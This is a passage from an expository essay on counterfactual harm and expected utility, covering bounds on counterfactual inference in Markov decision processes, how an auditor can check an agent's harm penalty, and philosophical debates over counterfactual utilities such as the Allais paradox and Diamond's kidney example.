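With β = 7, the harm rate falls by 71% to 76%, but the outcome also falls by 16% to 19%, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "a comparable level of overall outcome" suggests. The harm rates are calculated from the copula formula, not observed. It is unclear why the policy without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 for all three values of ρ, since the formula depends on ρ. If the researchers calculated that figure under only one value of ρ, the reductions for the other two compare harm rates that assume different correlations.

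### Bounds over every causal model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) takes a known transition function and a recorded trajectory, and computes bounds on what would have followed if the agent had acted differently. The bounds cover all the causal models that fit, which avoids choosing one joint distribution. Earlier work usually relied on one convenient causal model, the Gumbel-max model.

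A direct search is hopeless. Each possible value of the noise corresponds to a complete table giving the next state for every state and action, so with ten states and four actions there are 10⁴⁰ of them. Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to short formulas. Suppose an event with probability p has happened, and another event would have had probability p′ under a different action. Without further assumptions, the chance that the other event would have happened in this same case is at least

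max(0, (p′ − (1 − p)) / p)

and at most min(1, p′ / p). If the environment is deterministic, p is 1 and the two bounds coincide.

For a patient who died after treatment, p, the death rate with treatment, is 0.2 and p′, the survival rate without it, is 0.5. The bounds on the probability that this patient would have survived untreated are 0 and 1, so the records don't establish whether the treatment killed the patient. For a patient who died untreated, p is the death rate without treatment, 0.5, and p′ is the survival rate with it, 0.8. The bounds are then 0.6 and 1, so treatment would probably have saved this patient.

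Bounds as wide as 0 to 1 soon make planning over many steps impossible, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Under *counterfactual stability*, the outcome would have changed to a different one only if the other action raised the different outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Under *counterfactual monotonicity* (unrelated to the monotonicity above), observing an outcome can't make it less likely under another action, and failing to observe a possible outcome can't make it more likely.

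Stability is a bad assumption for measuring harm. Withholding treatment multiplies the probability of death by 2.5 and the probability of survival by 0.625, so under stability, a patient who died with treatment would also have died without it. This rules out the way treatment 2 actually works and gives it a harm of 0. Lally and colleagues say that users can drop either of the two assumptions where it doesn't fit, and give formulas for doing so.

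From these bounds, they built a decision process in which each transition has a range of probabilities, and found the policy with the best worst-case reward. They compared it with the Gumbel-max policy on 100 recorded trajectories in each of five environments. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the average worst-case value was 1,660 with their method and −85 with Gumbel-max. On a grid where moves often went wrong, it was −81 with their method and −230 with Gumbel-max. Their policy was chosen to maximize worst-case reward, so it should do better on this measure, and the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. Their method also ran 4 to 251 times as fast as Gumbel-max.

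The bounds are wider when outcomes depend more on chance. Their average width was 0.08 on a grid where moves usually succeeded and 0.55 on the unreliable grid. Dropping both assumptions raised these widths to 0.10 and 0.65. All the bounds are calculated from known transition probabilities, so estimating those probabilities from a log would add error.

### What an auditor can check

If the penalty is a trajectory reward, an auditor with the log can recompute every score and check that the agent received the right one. She can also test the model behind the scores wherever it predicts something observable. If it predicts 70% survival when the true rate is 80%, the error will be clear after a few hundred patients. She can reject some claims about harm too. For the treatment with the blood-test results above, the data refute a vendor's claim that it kills nobody who would have lived, but they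 neither confirm nor refute a claimed harm of 0.15.

Agents that respond to a penalty produce fewer of the records needed to check it. If an agent avoids room B because the door locks, it never produces evidence about the lock. The auditor can try the door herself, or have the agent take a small share of its actions at random where this is safe. To make those random actions useful, the log should include everything the agent observed and the probability with which it chose each action. Otherwise the agent might have acted on information missing from the log, like the doctor whose records implied zero harm.

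The auditor may also want to know how much harm the agent thinks it is causing. Behaviour alone can't determine this, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves, but it can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose an agent has learned the survival rates, maximizes the harm-penalized utility, and gives treatment 2 when the only alternative is no treatment. If the auditor knows that λ is 3, she can infer that the agent believes q is at most 0.1. If λ is 1, the agent would give the treatment regardless of what it believed about q. By subtracting a fixed amount of utility for giving the treatment, and raising that amount until the agent stops, she could find the product λq but not λ or q separately. An agent that believes the treatment kills 10% of patients and has a λ of 2 makes the same choices here as one that believes it kills 20% and has a λ of 1.

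In a simulator, the auditor can run the same case twice, which no doctor can do with a patient. She restores the starting state, keeps the random seed, changes the action and records both outcomes. With enough of these pairs, she can estimate the joint distribution of the outcomes directly, but only for the simulator. Two simulators with identical transition probabilities can turn random numbers into outcomes differently, just as the inert drug and the reversing drug do with the coin, and patient records may not show which simulator matches real patients.

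## Does adding counterfactuals to the description of outcomes save expected utility?

Expected utility theory leaves open what counts as an outcome. A designer can treat "died, but would have lived untreated" and "died, and would have died anyway" as different outcomes and give them different utilities. A harm-averse doctor then maximizes ordinary expected utility, and comparing the two treatments requires only these two outcomes and survival.

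| Outcome | Utility | Probability with treatment 1 | Probability with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dies, would have died untreated | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dies, would have lived untreated | −λ | 0 | 0.1 |

The expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.1λ, the same values that Richens and colleagues get by subtracting a harm penalty. If the treatments swap mechanisms, the probabilities swap too, but the utilities don't change. One fixed function therefore works in both hospitals, which no trajectory reward could do. But the function's input includes which kind of death a patient died, and the hospital's records don't show this. A designer who knows the causal model can average over the two kinds of death and score the records alone, but that average changes with the model.

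With the coarser outcomes "lives" and "dies", both treatments offer the same lottery, so a doctor who prefers treatment 1 isn't maximizing expected utility. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) make this kind of objection to utilities that depend on unrealized outcomes in *Russian roulette*. They compare two ways of winning $100 with a probability of 0.6. One is a single lottery. The other pays $100 half the time and otherwise leads to a second lottery, which pays $100 with a probability of 0.2. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1, and someone takes 10% off a lottery's value at each stage because the result is uncertain. The single lottery is then worth 0.54 and the two-stage one 0.531. Gelman and Mikhaeil don't call preferring the single lottery wrong, but they point out that it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

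The paper's title refers to a choice between a six-chamber and a seven-chamber revolver, each loaded with one bullet. Suppose a utility function gives 1 point for picking the six-chamber gun when only that gun would have spared the player, and half a point for picking the seven-chamber gun when only that one would have. If the two guns' results are independent, the expected utility is 5/42 for the six-chamber gun and 3/42 for the seven-chamber gun, so maximizing it means picking the more dangerous gun.

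Koch, Imai and the economist Tomasz Strzalecki reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* by applying the same numbers to a bail hearing. Of the arrestees a judge releases, 5/6 are not rearrested, compared with 6/7 of those given cash bail. If the results are again independent, bail prevents a new arrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who weighs harm done by the state twice as heavily as harm prevented will release people, and few would call that absurd. The revolver example is absurd because of its particular utilities, and ordinary utilities can be just as absurd.

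### Preferences over everything that could have happened

Formally, an outcome (d, y, x) consists of the decision d, a list y of what would happen under every available decision, and the known facts x about the case. A policy and a population together determine the probability of each outcome. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to the resulting probability distributions. The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes, so its standard proof applies unchanged. Preferences over these distributions satisfy the theorem's axioms exactly when they rank the distributions by the expected value of some function ũ(d; y, x), which is unique except for its zero point and unit.

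Ordinary utilities are a special case of additive ones. In Koch and Imai's summary, someone with an additive utility is indifferent only to how the potential outcomes depend on one another, while someone with an ordinary utility is also indifferent to counterfactual outcomes. Suppose two hospitals give treatment 2 to everyone, and 80% of patients survive in each. Someone with an ordinary utility is indifferent between the hospitals, even if different shares of patients would have survived without treatment.

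| Kind of utility | Untreated survival is 0.5 in one hospital and 0.1 in the other | Untreated survival is 0.5 in both, but the treatment kills 10% in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | indifferent | indifferent |
| Additive | may have a preference | indifferent |
| Harm-penalized | may have a preference | prefers the hospital without the killings |

Additive utilities are also the ones for which a trial can identify the ranking of policies.

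The theorem requires a preference between every pair of distributions, including some that no doctor could bring about. One would result from giving treatment 2 to exactly the 40% of patients it would save, which would make overall survival 0.9 with no harm. Another would result from giving it only to the 10% it would kill. To follow either policy, a doctor would have to know both of each patient's potential outcomes before deciding. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki call these *oracle policies* and include them so that the distributions cover the whole space. A real doctor with no information about her patients can choose only what share of them to treat, so her decisions give very little evidence about the other preferences the theorem requires.

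Even if we knew every choice she would make in one hospital with an oracle's knowledge, those choices would not fully determine her utility function. Suppose she values the number of options, out of treatment and no treatment, under which the patient would survive. Nothing she does changes that number, so within one hospital she is indifferent between all policies. But suppose two hospitals treat nobody and all their patients die. She prefers the hospital where treatment would have saved every patient to the one where it would have saved none, although the same things happen in both. In the paper, decision-makers therefore have to compare populations as well as policies, as a government does when it can afford a programme in only one of two cities.

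### The lottery tickets and the kidney

Philosophers reached the same redescription through two older puzzles. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) presents a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A person chooses between lotteries L1 and L2 and then, separately, between L3 and L4, before drawing one of 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
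|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same in both lotteries. Without those tickets, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4, so nobody can have both preferences and maximize the expected utility of money. The usual defence of having both is that winning nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a certain £2,400.

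In the other puzzle, which goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright. But the toss is a mixture of giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, so, as with the coin penalty, expected utility can't rank it above both.

According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the philosopher John Broome includes regret and fairness in the description of outcomes. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Bob gets the kidney because the doctor picked him", so preferring the toss no longer violates independence. Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes if they differ in a property that makes it rational to value them differently. The rule constrains preferences only if it also includes a *rational requirement of indifference*,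 under which a rational person must value two outcomes equally when no such property distinguishes them.

Bradley and Stefánsson think it isn't enough to label an outcome "fair", because the label doesn't explain what makes it fair. Their explanation is counterfactual. The coin landed heads and Bob got the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails. They build this into a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A complete possibility ω is a list of worlds, containing the actual world and the world that would have been actual under each of several suppositions. The desirability of a prospect A is

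Des(A) = Σ u(ω) · P(ω | A)

where the sum runs over all complete possibilities. The toss beats both gifts if "Bob gets it, but Ann would have on tails" is more desirable than "Bob gets it, and would have on tails too". The same device covers regret, which Broome has to add as a separate property.

Like expected counterfactual utility, this formula averages a utility over facts and counterfactuals together. Yet Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require people to maximize expected utility. They reserve the term "expected utility" for a stricter theory, which they prove requires unrealized outcomes to have no value of their own and to be statistically independent of what actually happens. They find the independence condition implausible. If a prize is in one of two boxes and the box you open is empty, you know you would have won by opening the other. The treatments also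 violate the condition, because a death after treatment 1 shows that the patient would have died untreated.

Both papers allow the harm-averse doctor to be rational, so much of their disagreement is about what to call the average. The argument from independence is also weaker than it looks, because a defender of the stricter theory can treat the patient's hidden traits as the uncertain states, as the causal model does. Those traits don't depend on which treatment the doctor chooses, so the correlation between facts and counterfactuals is not a problem. The remaining question is whether it matters to an outcome's value that a dead patient would otherwise have lived.

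### Does the theory still rule anything out?

If a designer may split outcomes at will, every pattern of choice seems to maximize some expected utility, and the theory becomes empty. An example from Koch, Imai and Strzalecki shows why this objection is serious. Three independent lotteries a, b and c each have three equally likely results: 2, 4 or 9 for a, 1, 6 or 8 for b, and 3, 5 or 7 for c. Someone who wants the lottery that is more likely to give the higher number prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, because the preferred lottery in each pair gives the higher number with probability 5/9.

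The paper denies that this apparent cycle violates transitivity, because choosing a when b was the alternative is a different outcome from choosing a when c was the alternative, so nothing ranks above itself. That is correct, but someone who is offered one swap at a time and treats each offer as a new choice between two lotteries will still pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with the lottery she started with. She avoids this if she considers all three lotteries together and gives each a single score. If the score is the expected number of rivals a lottery beats, all three score 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, so they tie.

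Broome's requirement of indifference would block adding a rejected alternative to the description of an outcome unless that alternative gave a good reason to value the outcome differently. It may well block distinguishing outcomes only by which options were available, while allowing a distinction between killing a patient and failing to save one. But then a judgement about reasons determines which outcomes count as different, and the axioms only require preferences among them to be consistent. How much the axioms can constrain preferences without such a judgement depends on what the designer adds to the outcome.

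The simplest addition to an outcome is what would have happened in the same case under the other choice. Suppose a single ticket decides both lotteries in each of Allais's pairs, and outcomes record the sum won and the sum the other lottery would have paid. Ticket 1 then gives "£0 instead of £2,400" to a person who chose L1 and to one who chose L3. Tickets 2–34 also lead to the same comparisons in both pairs, and on the remaining tickets both lotteries in a pair pay the same. So however strongly people feel regret, expected utility theory still requires anyone who prefers L2 to L1 to prefer L4 to L3, which makes Allais's pattern of preferring L2 and L3 irrational.

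It becomes permissible if each lottery has its own draw. We can check this with a formula for regret by the decision theorist David Bell, which the 2026 paper uses:

ũ = y + 1 − exp(−k(y − y′))

Here y is the sum won, y′ is what the other lottery would have paid, and k sets the strength of regret. With k = 0.003, the differences in expected utility are as follows.

| | L1 minus L2 | L3 minus L4 |
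|---|---|---|
| One ticket for both lotteries | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| A separate ticket for each | −4.2 | +98 |

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki assume separate draws when they use the formula to explain a related experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Bradley and Stefánsson don't need that assumption, because their outcomes include whether the rejected lottery *guaranteed* a prize. You can't tell that from a single ticket, because it is a fact about the lottery's chances.

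Independence also still applies after same-case counterfactuals are added to the outcomes. A hospital that wants to kill fewer than 1% of its patients, and doesn't care how many fewer, still violates it. So does a proposal by Gelman and Mikhaeil to apply counterfactual utilities to survival rates instead of individual outcomes. Suppose treating everyone is worth half a point if treatment has the higher survival rate, and nothing otherwise. In one hospital every patient lives only if treated, and in another every patient lives only if untreated, so treating everyone is worth 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Now mix the first hospital's patients with the second's in a ratio of 40 to 60. Treated survival is 40% and untreated survival is 60%, so treating everyone is worth 0, the same as in the second hospital alone, although independence requires it to be worth more in the mixture.

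Another defect of the proposal is that a utility defined for individual survival and death can be extended to survival rates in many ways. For the two revolvers, the extension that depends only on which gun is safer favours the seven-chamber gun by 0.5, while one that multiplies the probabilities favours the six-chamber gun by 1/21.

Adding the causal model to the outcome weakens expected utility theory more. "Stayed in room A, in a building where A locks" then differs from "stayed in room A, in a building where B locks", so the penalty for locked rooms becomes a utility function. But the theory then places almost no constraint on how an agent's ranking in one building relates to its ranking in another, so the agent could avoid locked rooms in one and seek them out in the other. Within a single known building, the utility is still a fixed function of the trajectory, so the theory still rules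 out the coin penalty and the delivery threshold. It also rules out a doctor who would choose treatment 1 if she knew the mechanisms were the original ones, and treatment 1 if she knew they were swapped, but treatment 2 if she didn't know which.

One drawback of adding counterfactuals to outcomes is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then requires preferences over self-contradictory lotteries, such as one in which treatment 2 saves 90% of patients under a model in which it saves 80%. A real doctor can't follow an oracle policy, but such a policy can be described without contradiction. Broome's outcomes raise the same difficulty. The theory requires someone to value an act that gives Ann the kidney "by a fair toss" however the coin lands, but a toss that gave her the kidney either way wouldn't be fair. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this conflict with what Broome calls the *rectangular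 field assumption*, which is that people have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states.

Jeffrey's theory doesn't make that assumption, because it compares only propositions that could be true. It still constrains preferences through its main axiom, *averaging*, which requires that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" is neither better than both nor worse than both.

The most drastic addition to the description of an outcome is the agent's policy. "Heads, shown by an agent that always shows heads" can then have a utility of −0.5, and "heads, shown by an agent that tosses a fair coin" a utility of 0. More generally, if an objective J(π) gives each policy a number, we can assign the utility J(π) to every outcome that π could produce, and the expected utility of π is then J(π). The coin penalty, the delivery threshold and the 1% limit on killings can therefore all be written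 as expected utilities. The only rankings still excluded are those that no assignment of numbers to policies can reproduce, such as cycles and some lexicographic orderings.

Independence still formally applies. If someone tosses a coin to choose between running an agent that always shows heads and one that always shows tails, the arrangement is worth −0.5, while a single agent that tosses the coin itself is worth 0. But a designer can avoid any conflict by counting the first toss as part of the agent. The objection that independence is empty succeeds here, because the axiom no longer limits which policies an agent may prefer.

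### An outcome that nobody observes

Some statisticians object to adding counterfactuals at all. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki report that Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", and that Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud object to basing public policy on a metaphysics that nobody can verify. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply that decision-makers should settle what they care about, and that a statistician's job is to find the best decision given those concerns. This fairly answers the charge of incoherence, but it leaves open where the probabilities would come from.

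An agent can maximize expected utility over outcomes it will never observe. People who make wills, for example, care about what happens after they die. Others will see what happens to the money, and later donors can learn from it. But no one will ever observe how a patient who died after treatment would have fared without it. A structural causal model gives that question a well-defined answer, but the axioms of expected utility don't tell the doctor which of the models that fit her data to believe.

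The philosopher Alan Hájek doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In *Contra Counterfactism*, he asks whether there is a specific number of heads that a coin would have shown if he had tossed it 1,000 times. He attributes the view that there is such a number to several philosophers, including Bradley and Stefánsson. If an untreated patient's survival is a matter of chance in the same way, there may be no fact about whether a patient who died on treatment would have lived without it.

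Koch, Imai and Strzalecki point out that their axioms hold whether each patient's potential outcomes are fixed or random, because the theorem needs only a joint probability distribution. But a joint distribution makes sense only if it is meaningful to ask how likely it is that a patient would die if treated and survive if untreated. A doctor who doubts this could use an outcome that assumes less, such as "died, when half of untreated patients survive". A trial can establish the survival rate of untreated patients, but that rate is the same for treatments 1 and 2, so she would again have no reason to prefer the treatment that never kills.
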